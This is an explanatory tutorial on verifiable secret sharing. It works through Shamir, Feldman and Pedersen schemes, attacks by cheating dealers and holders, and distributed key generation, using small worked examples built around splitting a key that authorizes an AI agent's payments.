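# Verifiable secret sharing for splitting control of an authorization key

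## Splitting a signing key among several holders, and the trouble with a dishonest dealer

Verifiable secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for dividing a secret number among several people, organisations or machines. Any large enough group of them can recover the secret, a smaller group learns nothing about it, and every member can check that the piece they received is good. Cryptographers had achieved the first two properties by 1979. They added the check in 1985 because the older method fails when the person handing out the pieces is dishonest.

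The secret is usually a key, and some keys grant permission. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, pay its suppliers' invoices. To limit what the agent can pay, the company places an enforcement gate in front of the bank account. The agent can draft payment orders, but the gate, a piece of code, refuses any order that lacks a valid digital signature. Some real systems already work in a similar way. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, authorizes agents through signed grants called mandates, and its rules require deterministic code to do the checking, even where an AI system fills the role. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes mandates as signed objects that record what a user has allowed an agent to do. In all such arrangements, whoever holds the signing key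 can authorize the agent's actions.

### One key, one holder

A digital signature depends on two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. The owner publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits the message. If the message is an invoice and someone changes the amount by a cent, the check fails. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an infeasible amount of computation. A private key is an authorization key when a system accepts its signature as permission for an action.

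The gate in the invoice example stores only the public key, so a thief who reads the gate's memory still cannot sign. But a thief who copies the private key can produce signatures that the gate cannot distinguish from the owner's. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) note in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, that a recipient can show a signature to a third party as evidence that the claimed signatory made it. This helps in an honest dispute, but after a theft the same evidence wrongly implicates the key's owner.

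Besides having the key stolen, a single holder may lose it, leaving nobody able to approve anything, or misuse it to pay a friend. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) explained why the obvious remedies are poor. Keeping one well-guarded copy is the most secure arrangement, but a computer breakdown or a sudden death can make that copy permanently inaccessible. Extra copies guard against loss but give intruders more places to break into, and encrypting the key creates another key to protect.

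Requiring several people to act together is an old way to control access, but with physical locks, the number of locks and keys grows quickly. Shamir took an example from a combinatorics textbook in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every possible group of five needs its own lock that none of its members can open, which makes 462 locks. Each scientist must carry a key to the lock for every group of five that excludes them, which makes 252 keys. If numbers replace the locks, each scientist needs to keep only one number, no longer than the secret itself.

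### Hiding a number on a line

Two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A dealer can therefore make the secret the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and give each person a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the secret. To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola, and in general, to require k people, a polynomial of degree k − 1. This works because of a theorem stated in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) that exactly one polynomial of degree less than k passes through k given points with different horizontal positions.

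The dealer splits the secret into pieces, called shares, and gives one to each holder, which may be a person or a machine. A k-of-n scheme has n holders, and any k of them suffice.

Ordinary arithmetic would leak information, so the scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime. Working modulo 11, for example, means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 7 + 6 = 13 becomes 2. Negative numbers wrap round, so −1 becomes 10. Division also works because 11 is prime, which means every number except zero has a partner that multiplies with it to give 1. The partner of 2 is 6, since 2 × 6 = 12, which becomes 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6.

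Now for an example small enough to do by hand: a 2-of-3 key whose secret value is 7. The dealer picks a random slope between 0 and 10, say 3, and so has the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11.

Holder 1 receives f(1) = 10. Holder 2 receives f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and holder 3 receives f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Splitting a real key works the same way, but with a prime hundreds of bits long. The prime has to be larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

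To recover the secret, the holders multiply each share by a weight and add up the results, a procedure called Lagrange interpolation. The weight for holder i is the product, over every other participating holder j, of j / (j − i). When holders 1 and 2 meet, holder 1's weight is 2 / (2 − 1) = 2 and holder 2's is 1 / (1 − 2) = −1, so they compute

2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

For holders 1 and 3, the weights involve division by 2 and come to 7 and 5, so the sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11. For holders 2 and 3, the weights are 3 and −2, and 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The weights depend only on which holders take part, not on their shares, so anyone can compute them in advance.

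### What one share gives away

Holder 1, whose share is 10, knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10. If the secret is 0, the slope is 10; if the secret is 1, the slope is 9; and so on for all eleven possible secrets. Because each possible secret matches exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope uniformly at random, the share gives holder 1 no information about the secret. The same argument applies to k − 1 holders pooling their shares in a larger scheme, since exactly one polynomial fits their shares for each possible secret.

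This is stronger than most security claims in cryptography because it does not rest on any problem being hard. An attacker with unlimited computing power and one share still has eleven equally good lines to choose from. But the dealer must be willing to use every slope, and the arithmetic must be modulo 11. If the dealer refused to use a slope of 0 because it looked too simple, holder 1 could rule out 10 as the secret. With ordinary whole numbers, holder 2's share would have been 13, which is the secret plus twice a whole number, so holder 2 could conclude that the secret is odd. Modulo 11, doubling the slope can produce any remainder, so holder 2 cannot draw that conclusion.

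Shamir recommended setting n to 2k − 1. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the key from the remaining three, and an intruder who steals two of those three learns nothing. The choice of k and n also determines how many holders are needed to act (k) and how many can block action by refusing (n − k + 1). Some holders can be given more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques with a 3-of-n key, the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs one colleague. G. R. Blakley published a different scheme in the same year that uses intersecting planes instead of polynomials. Shamir judged it somewhat less efficient.

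In the cheque example, the executives carry their shares on magnetic cards and insert them into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs, and destroys its temporary copy. An attacker who controls the device while it holds the whole key can steal it. Threshold signatures, which came later, remove this risk. A more basic weakness concerns the dealer.

### One wrong share

So far we have assumed that the dealer computes the shares correctly. In the invoice example, the dealer might be the contractor who installed the payment system, or an administrator about to leave the company on bad terms. Such a dealer could send holders 1 and 2 their correct shares, 10 and 2, but send holder 3 the number 6 instead of 5. Holder 3 would have no reason to suspect this, since any number from 0 to 10 could be a valid share. The error would appear only when the holders tried to use their shares.

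| Holders who meet | Shares they pool | Line through those shares | Secret they recover | Share that would put the absent holder on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 and 2 | 7 + 3x | 7 | 5 for holder 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 and 6 | 1 + 9x | 1 | 8 for holder 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 5 + 4x | 5 | 9 for holder 1 |

Each pair of holders gets an answer, with no sign of an error in the calculation. If all three compare their shares, they will see that the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot tell from the shares alone whose is wrong. As the last column shows, changing any one of the three shares would put the points on one line, and each change gives a different secret.

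Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues described this problem in 1985 in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults*. They observed that a holder can never be sure that the polynomial through everyone else's points also passes through their own. With a dishonest dealer, they added, "there is no secret to speak of", because nothing fixes in advance which number the shares are supposed to encode. The table shows an example. The holders never saw the dealer's line, so they have no basis for calling 7 the real secret and the other two values mistakes. They have only their three shares, which are not consistent with any single secret.

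### A holder who lies

The scheme is unsafe even with an honest dealer, because a holder can announce a false share during recovery. In the simplest attack, holder 2 announces a share of 3 instead of 2, and the recovered secret is wrong. Tompa and Woll found a worse attack, in which the cheater learns the true secret while the others accept a false one.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 agree to pool their correct shares, 10 and 2. To cheat, holder 1 chooses a second line, 10 + 6x, which has the value −1 at position 0 and the value 0 at holder 2's position. Its value at position 1 is 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Holder 1 adds that 5 to the real share and gets 15, which is 4 modulo 11, and announces 4. The two then compute 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. Holder 2 believes the secret is 6, but holder 1 knows that this answer is exactly one too low and privately corrects it to 7.

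Holder 1 needed to know who else was taking part, but not their shares, and the trick works equally well against k − 1 honest holders at once. Picking a much larger prime, so that most numbers are not legal secrets, does not help much because the false result is only one less than the true one, so it is nearly always legal too.

Tompa and Woll give the holders secret, randomly chosen positions instead of 1, 2 and 3, so a cheater no longer knows where the second line must equal zero. With s possible secrets and a prime p, the chance of a successful deception is then at most (s − 1)(k − 1)/(p − k). For a million possible secrets, k = 2 and a prime around a trillion, that is at most about one in a million. The cheater still learns the secret, while the victims learn only that someone cheated, so Tompa and Woll also hide the real secret at a random place in a sequence of dummies.

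A simpler defence is for the dealer to sign every share. Holder 1 then cannot announce 4, because the dealer signed 10. Feldman (1987) pointed out in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that this fails against a dishonest dealer, who will sign bad shares too. In our example, the dealer would sign holder 3's incorrect share of 6 instead of the correct 5. Feldman added that the recovered secret could depend on which dishonest holders decide to show their shares. Suppose holder 3 is colluding with the dealer. If holder 3 stays away, holders 1 and 2 recover 7, but if holder 3 arrives before holder 2, holders 1 and 3 recover 1.

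### Groups and discrete logarithms

The solution to the dishonest-dealer problem uses a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. The calculation is done in a group, which is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into another element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element must leave every other unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse. The running example uses the group of powers of 2 modulo 23.

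| Exponent x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^x modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The next power, 2^11, is 1 again, and the powers repeat from there. The group therefore has eleven elements, and exponents matter only modulo 11. Secrets, slopes and shares are exponents, so they are computed modulo q = 11, while group elements are computed modulo p = 23. The number g = 2 is called a generator of the group because its powers include every element.

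Multiplying two elements adds their exponents. From the table, 2^7 is 13 and 2^3 is 8. Their product is 104, which leaves 12 modulo 23, and 2^10 is also 12. So a person who sees only 13 and 8 can compute the group element for the sum of the two hidden exponents without knowing either of them.

Finding the exponent from the element is the discrete logarithm problem. With a table of eleven entries, you can look up the answer. Feldman had in mind primes of around 1,000 bits, some 300 decimal digits, for which computing a power takes at most about 2,000 multiplications but the table would be too long to write out. No efficient method of solving the problem on ordinary computers is known when the prime is well chosen. Feldman warned against primes for which p − 1 has only small factors, because fast methods exist for those. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard for well-chosen primes, so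 the protection it gives is in that respect weaker than the secrecy of the shares, which needs no assumption.

For signature schemes that use such groups, the public key is the generator raised to the private key. The private key 7 has the public key 2^7 = 13, which the enforcement gate stores. This gives the holders a limited test. If holders 1 and 3 recover 1, they can compute 2^1 = 2, see that it is not 13, and know that something went wrong. Holder 2, cheated into accepting 6, would compute 2^6 = 18 and notice as well.

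But the test comes too late, because it works only after a group has combined its shares into a candidate key. That may happen in an emergency, years after the dealer has gone, and by then a cheating holder already has the real key. Holder 3 needs to check the share on the day it arrives. Holder 3 can compute 2^6 = 18 that day but has nothing to compare it with, since 13 is the public counterpart of the secret, not of the share. Showing holder 3 the dealer's line would let holder 3 check the share, but it would also reveal the key. Holders therefore need a way to check their shares without seeing the secret.

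## Shares that can be checked, 1985 to 1991

A verifiable secret sharing (VSS) scheme lets each holder test their share when it arrives. If the dealer follows the protocol, every holder who also follows it accepts their share. If the dealer cheats, honest holders may still accept their shares, but any k of those shares must then recover the same secret. When the dealer is honest, k − 1 holders must learn nothing useful about the secret, even if they pool their shares and study everything the dealer has published.

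Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, stated the conditions on acceptance formally. An honest holder accepts an honest dealer's share with probability 1. The probability that two accepting groups recover different secrets is negligible, meaning it shrinks so quickly as keys get longer that designers can ignore it. Schemes differ in how strongly they protect the secret from k − 1 holders. In some, as in Shamir's, those holders learn nothing at all. In others, the published values determine the secret, but computing it from them would take infeasibly long.

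These conditions do not specify which secret the dealer must share. Pedersen points out that the holders know nothing about the secret while they run the test, so it "could be whatever the dealer claims". Suppose the dealer should split the key 7 but splits 5 instead, using the line 5 + 4x. The shares are 9, 2 and 6. Every holder accepts, every pair recovers 5, and the dealer has met all the conditions, but the gate would reject any signature made with 5. The conditions also do not stop the dealer from keeping a copy of the key, and the test cannot prevent a dishonest holder from misusing a valid share.

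### The first scheme

Chor and colleagues wanted VSS for a different problem, which was tossing a coin among several people over a network. Each person sends an encrypted bit, then everyone decrypts their own, and the result depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Whoever decrypts last can work out the result beforehand and refuse to decrypt if they dislike it. If each person has first split their bit into shares among the others, the others can recover a withheld bit, but only if the shares are valid.

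The 1985 scheme by Chor and colleagues shares a single bit, and a longer secret takes one run per bit. The dealer multiplies several large secret primes and publishes the product, N. The dealer then picks a random number whose last binary digit is the secret bit and publishes its cube modulo N. Anyone who can factor N can undo the cubing and read the bit, and Chor and colleagues assume that nobody else can.

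A share in this scheme is a way of splitting N into two factors. Each participant gets one from the dealer through oblivious transfer, a message exchange that keeps the dealer from learning which split the participant received. A split puts some of the primes into one factor and the rest into the other, so t splits sort the primes into at most 2^t groups. If there are 2^t + 1 primes, at least two remain in the same group, and t dishonest participants cannot finish the factoring. The honest participants together hold more splits, which separate all the primes with very high probability.

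Tolerating ten dishonest participants therefore takes 1,025 primes, and tolerating twenty takes more than a million. Feldman reports that the number of dishonest participants the scheme can tolerate grows only logarithmically with n, and that the communication grows exponentially with that number. No t participants can recover the secret and any n − t can, but the scheme guarantees nothing for group sizes in between. The dealer also has to interact separately with every participant. According to Feldman, two later schemes allowed any threshold, but one still needed interaction and the other needed either interaction or a public source of random numbers that everybody trusts.

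### Feldman's scheme

Feldman got rid of the conversations in 1987. Only the dealer sends messages, and each holder checks their share alone. Alongside the private shares, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial. A commitment is a published value that binds its author to a hidden number. Here it is simply the generator raised to that number. For the line 7 + 3x and the generator 2, the commitments are

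2^7 = 13 and 2^3 = 8 modulo 23.

Holder i raises 2 to the power of their share and compares the result with 13 × 8^i, modulo 23. The two agree for a correct share because 13 × 8^i = 2^7 × 2^(3i) = 2^(7 + 3i), and 7 + 3i is the height of the dealer's line at position i. Holder 2, whose share is 2, gets 2^2 = 4 and 13 × 8^2 = 832, which is also 4 modulo 23. The last row of the table shows the false share that went unnoticed under Shamir's scheme.

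| Holder | Share | 2^share modulo 23 | 13 × 8^i modulo 23 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 | accept |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | accept |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 | accept |
| 3 | 6 (false) | 18 | 9 | reject |

For a general k, the dealer publishes k commitments, C_0 to C_(k−1), and holder i checks that

g^share = C_0 × C_1^i × C_2^(i²) × … × C_(k−1)^(i^(k−1)) modulo p.

Holders also have to count the commitments, since an extra one would raise the threshold.

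In the toy group, each exponent from 0 to 10 gives a different element, so exactly one share passes each holder's test. The passing shares all lie on the line the dealer committed to. Even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not find a different share that passes.

The same test works during recovery. In the attack by Tompa and Woll, holder 1 announced 4 instead of 10, and holder 2 accepted a false key. With the test, holder 2 computes 2^4 = 16, which does not match the 12 obtained from the commitments, and rejects the announcement. Holder 1 can still compute the key, because holder 2 has by then announced a true share. But holder 2 knows that holder 1 announced a false one.

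### Everyone must see the same commitments

All of this assumes that the dealer cannot show different commitments to different holders. Suppose the dealer sends holders 1 and 2 the correct pair, 13 and 8, but sends holder 3 the pair 13 and 13, along with the false share 6. Holder 3's test passes because 2^6 and 13 × 13^3 are both 18 modulo 23. Holder 3 now has a point on the line 7 + 7x, while the others have points on 7 + 3x, and holders 1 and 3 would again recover 1 instead of 7. Checking the first commitment against the gate's public key would not expose the deception, since that commitment is 13 in both versions.

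Feldman's protocol therefore assumes a broadcast channel, on which every participant receives the same message. Ordinary networks do not guarantee this, so a dealer could email three people different messages. Feldman calls the assumption "very strong" and proposes replacing the channel with a procedure in which the participants exchange messages to agree on what the dealer sent. The simplest version works if fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest. A more elaborate version works if fewer than half are dishonest and the participants start out with secure digital signatures.

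A less demanding method works if the holders are willing to stop when something looks wrong. Each holder sends the commitments they received to all the others, and anyone who sees a mismatch stops. Chen and Lindell (2024), in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, use this method, called an echo broadcast, and note that a short fingerprint of the commitments is enough. However, a single holder can halt the setup by echoing the wrong values.

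### What the commitments give away

The first commitment, 13, is the generator raised to the secret, so anyone can use it to test guesses. If the secret were a four-digit PIN, an outsider could quickly try all 10,000 possibilities. Feldman's original scheme prevents this by choosing a long random exponent and hiding the secret in a few of its bits. Guessing those bits is as hard as computing the whole exponent.

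For an authorization key the leak does no harm, because 13 is the public key, which the gate already stores. Pedersen (1992), in *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem*, made the general point that perfect secrecy is unnecessary in public-key systems where the public key already determines the secret key. Chen and Lindell regard the leak as a feature because it ties the shares to the actual key. It also fills a gap in the definition of VSS, which does not require the dealer to split the correct key. A dealer who splits 5 instead of 7 has to publish 2^5 = 9 as the first commitment, and holders who know the gate's public key can see that it should be 13.

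That leaves the commitment to the slope, 8, which nobody would otherwise publish. It gives a dishonest holder 1 no new information, because holder 1 can compute it from the public key, 13, and the share 10, which is a random number. Since 2^10 = 12 must equal 13 times the second commitment, holder 1 divides 12 by 13 modulo 23 and gets 8. The same reasoning applies to k − 1 holders in a larger scheme, and it is the core of the proof that the scheme is safe.

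Feldman could complete that proof only for attackers who decide in advance which holders to corrupt. To handle attackers who choose as they go, Feldman had the dealer secretly shuffle the shares first, which adds a second round of messages. Feldman conjectured that the version without shuffling is also secure, and Chen and Lindell describe that version as the classic protocol.

### Pedersen's scheme

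Some secrets, such as votes and passwords, have no public counterpart. For these, Pedersen designed commitments that reveal nothing about the secret, and presented them at a cryptography conference in 1991. The scheme needs a second generator, h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g it is. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre could pick h, or the participants could pick it together by tossing coins. In the toy group, let h be 3.

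To commit to a number s, the dealer picks a random number t and publishes g^s × h^t. Every coefficient of the secret line now needs a random companion, so the dealer draws a whole second line, say 4 + 6x, and publishes

2^7 × 3^4 = 18 and 2^3 × 3^6 = 13 modulo 23.

(The second value equals the public key only by coincidence, because the numbers are small.) Each holder receives two numbers, the heights of the two lines at their position. Holder i raises 2 to the first number and 3 to the second, multiplies the results, and compares the product with 18 × 13^i.

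| Holder | Pair received | 2^first × 3^second modulo 23 | 18 × 13^i modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 10) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (2, 5) | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 9 | 9 |

This hides the key perfectly, so even unlimited computing power would not help holder 1 find it. Suppose the secret were 0. The line through 0 and holder 1's share would be 10x. If the dealer's second line had been 9 + x, holder 1 would still have received the pair (10, 10), and the commitments would still have been 2^0 × 3^9 = 18 and 2^10 × 3^1 = 13. Every other candidate for the secret also has one second line that gives the same pair and commitments. Because the dealer chose the second line at random, holder 1 has no reason to prefer any candidate.

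The weakness is that a dealer who knows the logarithm of 3 to base 2 can make a holder accept a false share. The table of powers of 2 shows that 3 is 2^8, so in this small group everyone can find this logarithm, which is supposed to be unknown. To give holder 3 the false share 6, the dealer needs a second number t that gives the same product as the correct pair, (5, 0), which is 2^5 = 9 modulo 23. This requires 6 + 8t to equal 5 modulo 11, so t = 4. Holder 3 receives (6, 4), computes 2^6 × 3^4 = 18 × 12 = 216, which is 9 modulo 23, and accepts.

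Later, holders 1 and 3 would recover the pair (1, 2), and holders 1 and 2 would recover (7, 4). Both pairs fit the first commitment, since 2^1 × 3^2 and 2^7 × 3^4 are both 18, so the holders could not settle the dispute by checking what the dealer published.

Pedersen proved that a dealer cannot cheat without being able to compute the logarithm of h. If two different pairs (a, b) and (c, d) give the same product, the logarithm is (a − c) / (d − b). For (5, 0) and (6, 4), this is (5 − 6) / (4 − 0) = −1/4, which is 8 modulo 11. A dealer who can deceive holder 3 can therefore solve the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do for a well-chosen large prime. However, the holders have no protection if the dealer picks h.

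The extra secrecy adds little overhead. A share is twice as long as the secret, and handing out or checking shares takes about 2k multiplications for each bit of the secret. For a 256-bit key and k = 2, that is roughly a thousand multiplications.

### Why one-way checking cannot have everything

Feldman's scheme prevents even a dealer with unlimited computing power from passing off inconsistent shares as valid, but a holder with the same power could compute the secret. Pedersen's scheme hides the secret from such a holder, but such a dealer could distribute inconsistent shares that pass the check. Pedersen showed that no non-interactive scheme can resist both.

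Suppose a dealer publishes some information and sends each holder a share, which the holder tests against that information. If k − 1 dishonest holders pool their shares and know the test the next holder will run, they can try every possible share for that holder until one passes. They will find one, because the real share passes. If even an all-powerful dealer cannot hand out inconsistent shares, every share that passes must give the same secret when combined with theirs, so they can compute the secret from whichever one they find.

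With Feldman's commitments, holder 1 can carry out this search by hand. Holder 2's share must satisfy 2^share = 4, and 2 is the only one of the eleven candidates that does. Holder 1 then combines it with their own share to get the key, 7. With Pedersen's commitments the search fails, because eleven different pairs pass holder 2's test and each leads to a different secret. However, a dishonest dealer needs only one of the other ten pairs to give holder 2 a false share that passes the test.

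The search is infeasible in practice for a key of normal length, so the result is no objection to using either scheme. A designer does have to choose whether secrecy or the check on the shares will depend on the discrete logarithm problem. For an authorization key, the choice is fairly easy. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can derive the private key from the public key, so perfect hiding during setup would not keep the key from such an attacker. Feldman's scheme is therefore sufficient, and it is simpler.

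### Letting the holders talk to each other

Pedersen's argument requires a test that dishonest holders can run in advance on their own. They cannot do this if the test depends on other holders' private information or on coin tosses made after the shares are distributed. By 1991 cryptographers had schemes whose tests cannot be run in advance this way, and in which neither secrecy nor consistency relies on a computationally hard problem. These schemes assume instead that each pair of participants has a private channel and that enough participants are honest.

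In *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (1988), Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård check the dealer with random challenges. After sharing the secret line, the dealer shares an extra random line. Another participant tosses a coin to decide whether the dealer must publish the extra line or the sum of the two lines, and each holder checks the published line against the shares they received. Neither published line alone gives away the secret line, but both together would, so the dealer never publishes both for the same extra line.

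If the extra line is 4 + 6x, holder 3 should receive 0 from it. The two lines add up to 9x modulo 11, which equals 5 at position 3. If holder 3 received the false share 6 from the secret line, the total is 6 + 0 = 6, and holder 3 complains. The dealer could prevent the complaint by sending holder 3 a 10 instead of the 0, which makes the total 16, or 5 modulo 11. But this exposes the cheating if the coin lands the other way and the dealer has to publish the extra line itself. A cheating dealer who doesn't know the coin toss in advance passes a round with probability one half, and passes twenty fair rounds about once in a million attempts. The participants take turns tossing the coin because some of them may be colluding with the dealer.

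The scheme in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) has a version with no chance of error. It uses a polynomial in two variables, B(x, y), with the secret at B(0, 0). As the notes *Bivariate polynomial based secret sharing* explain, holder i receives two slices of the polynomial, B(x, i) and B(i, y), and any two holders can compare the points their slices share. For example, if the dealer uses B(x, y) = (7 + 3x) + (4 + 6x)y modulo 11, holder 1 can compute B(1, 2) from the slice 10 + 10y and holder 2 can compute it from the slice 4 + 4x. Both get 8. If they get different answers, either the dealer or one of the two has cheated.

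Both 1988 schemes require more than two thirds of the participants to be honest. That is enough for the participants to build a broadcast channel out of private messages, although explanations such as the one by Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a research blog, assume for simplicity that the channel already exists. Neither scheme covers a 2-of-3 key, because one dishonest holder out of three is exactly a third. A group needs at least four participants to withstand one dishonest participant.

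A year later, Rabin and Ben-Or, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, raised the limit on dishonest participants from a third to a half. They had to assume a broadcast channel and accept a tiny probability of error, and they showed that some error is unavoidable once a third of the participants may be dishonest. Their main new tool provides some of the functions of a digital signature without relying on a computationally hard problem. Suppose holder 2 has a share whose value is 2, and the dealer wants holder 2 to be able to prove to holder 1 that it is genuine. The dealer picks two random numbers, y = 5 and b = 3, and computes c = 2 + 3 × 5 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. Holder 2 gets the share and y. Holder 1 gets b and c, which reveal nothing about the share. When holder 2 later announces the share and y, holder 1 accepts the share only if share + b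 × y = c modulo 11.

If holder 2 wants to announce 3 instead, only one value of y will work, and it depends on b, which holder 2 has never seen. The chance of guessing it is one in ten here and negligible for a large prime. To catch a dealer who hands out numbers that do not match, the participants use many such sets and open a random half of them. Each holder also splits their own share among the others, so nobody can change it later.

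| Scheme | Secrecy depends on | Consistent shares depend on | Dishonest holders tolerated out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman | discrete logarithms being hard | no hard problem | 4 |
| Pedersen | no hard problem | discrete logarithms being hard | 4 |
| Ben-Or and colleagues | no hard problem | no hard problem | 3 |
| Chaum and colleagues | no hard problem | luck never favouring the cheat (tiny risk) | 3 |
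| Rabin and Ben-Or | no hard problem | luck never favouring the cheat (tiny risk) | 4 |

Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes do not require all the holders to be online to answer one another, a practical advantage that the table leaves out. Pedersen remarks that a dealer could distribute the shares by mail.

### Dealing with complaints

Even in a non-interactive scheme, someone has to respond when a share fails its test. If holder 3 announces that their share is bad, the others cannot tell whether the dealer sent a false share or holder 3 is lying about a good one. A common solution is for the dealer to publish the disputed share so that everyone can test it. If the dealer refuses or the published share fails, the holders reject the dealer. An honest dealer reveals nothing new to dishonest holders by publishing the share, because only a dishonest holder would complain about an honest dealer,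 and that holder already knows the share.

This reasoning has a gap for a 2-of-3 key. If holder 3 lies and the dealer publishes the 5, then holder 1, who has the 10, knows two points on the line and can compute the key alone. Holder 2 can do the same. The proofs allow this because they guarantee secrecy only against dishonest holders, and both of these holders are honest. Rabin and Ben-Or noticed that guarantees of this kind can let an honest participant learn too much. Their remedy is to set the threshold one higher than the expected number of cheats requires, which for a single cheat means a 3-of-5 key. If no gate accepts the key yet, the holders can also discard it and start again.

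### When most of the holders may be dishonest

Many real keys have only two holders. In a 2-of-2 split, for example, a user might keep one share on a phone while a wallet provider keeps the other on a server. Each holder wants protection even if the other is dishonest, so the scheme cannot assume an honest majority.

When half or more of the holders are dishonest, no scheme can both keep the key from them and guarantee that the protocol will finish. Suppose c of the n holders are dishonest. The threshold k must be greater than c to keep the key from them, and at most n − c so that the honest holders can manage without them. Both are possible only if c is less than n − c, which means fewer than half the holders are dishonest. With two holders, one of them dishonest, k would have to be at least 2 and at most 1. If a user and a provider's server hold the two shares and both are needed, the user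 cannot use the key when the server stops answering.

Chen and Lindell, at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, proved that a version of Feldman's scheme is still secure in this situation with up to k − 1 dishonest parties, for any threshold, including k = n. In the first of two rounds, the dealer sends every holder a share, the commitments and a zero-knowledge proof that the dealer knows the numbers behind the commitments, without revealing them. In the second, each holder checks the share and the proof, then sends the commitments to the others. Anyone who finds an error or a mismatch aborts. There is no complaint phase because nobody tries to repair a failed run.

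The proof is necessary because a dealer who does not know the key can still produce a share that passes the test. Holder 1 could compute the commitment 8 from the public key 13 and the share 10, which showed that Feldman's commitments were harmless. A dealer can use the same calculation to cheat by copying somebody else's public key, inventing a share for the one honest holder, and computing a second commitment to match. This cannot happen with an honest majority, because the honest holders' shares are enough to determine the whole polynomial. Chen and Lindell mention that naive implementations sometimes omit the proof.

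Holders who finish the protocol can rely on their shares being consistent, but some honest holders may finish while others abort. During setup this is mostly a nuisance, since the parties notice at once and can try again, though a party determined to block the setup can do so indefinitely.

A bad share is a more serious problem for a holder who is offline at the time, such as a backup server that connects only months later and might then find that its share is useless. Chen and Lindell have the dealer encrypt the absent holders' shares in a form that the k online holders can check without decrypting. If at least one honest online holder completes the protocol, every honest absent holder is certain to get a good share.

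In a 2-of-2 split, consistency hardly matters, because any two points lie on some line and there is only one pair of holders. The provider learns from the test that its share and the user's belong to the key the gate accepts. But if the user was the dealer, the provider's share does not restrain the user, who chose the line, knows that the key is 7, and can sign alone.

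## Creating a key that nobody has ever held

The dealer still knows the key and can sign alone, even after the holders have verified their shares. A promise to delete the key afterwards gives little assurance, because the dealer cannot prove that they kept no copy.

Pedersen (1991), in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, removed this problem by making every holder a dealer. Each holder picks a random secret and splits it among the whole group. The key is the sum of all these secrets, but nobody computes that sum. This kind of protocol is called distributed key generation (DKG). Pedersen designed his mainly for organisations that receive encrypted messages, and noted that the same keys could also sign.

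### Three lines that add up to one

Suppose three holders want a 2-of-3 key. Each picks a random line. Holder 1 picks 2 + x, holder 2 picks 4 + 5x and holder 3 picks 1 + 8x. The constant terms 2, 4 and 1 are their secret contributions to the key.

The holders settle the public key first. Each raises the generator, 2, to their own contribution, which gives 4, 16 and 2. They do not publish these numbers straight away. Each first publishes a commitment that hides the number, like a sealed envelope, and they open the envelopes only when all three are in. The public key is the product,

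4 × 16 × 2 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23.

This is 2^(2 + 4 + 1) = 2^7, so the holders now have a public key whose private key none of them knows.

Next, the holders share their contributions using Feldman's scheme. Each holder publishes a commitment to their slope and privately sends every other holder a signed share. Holder 3, for example, receives 8 from holder 2 and checks that 2^8 equals 16 × 9^3 modulo 23. Both are 3, so holder 3 accepts. Finally, each holder adds up the shares they received and the one they dealt to themselves.

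| Dealer | Line | Share for holder 1 | Share for holder 2 | Share for holder 3 | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 and 2 |
| Holder 2 | 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 | 16 and 9 |
| Holder 3 | 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Combined | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 | 13 and 8 |

The last row adds the lines and shares modulo 11 and multiplies the commitments modulo 23. The holders get the same shares and commitments that a dealer using the line 7 + 3x would have given them.

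The key is unpredictable if just one holder picks a random contribution and the others choose theirs independently of it. Even if holders 2 and 3 agree in advance to contribute 4 and 1, the key is 5 plus holder 1's random number, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

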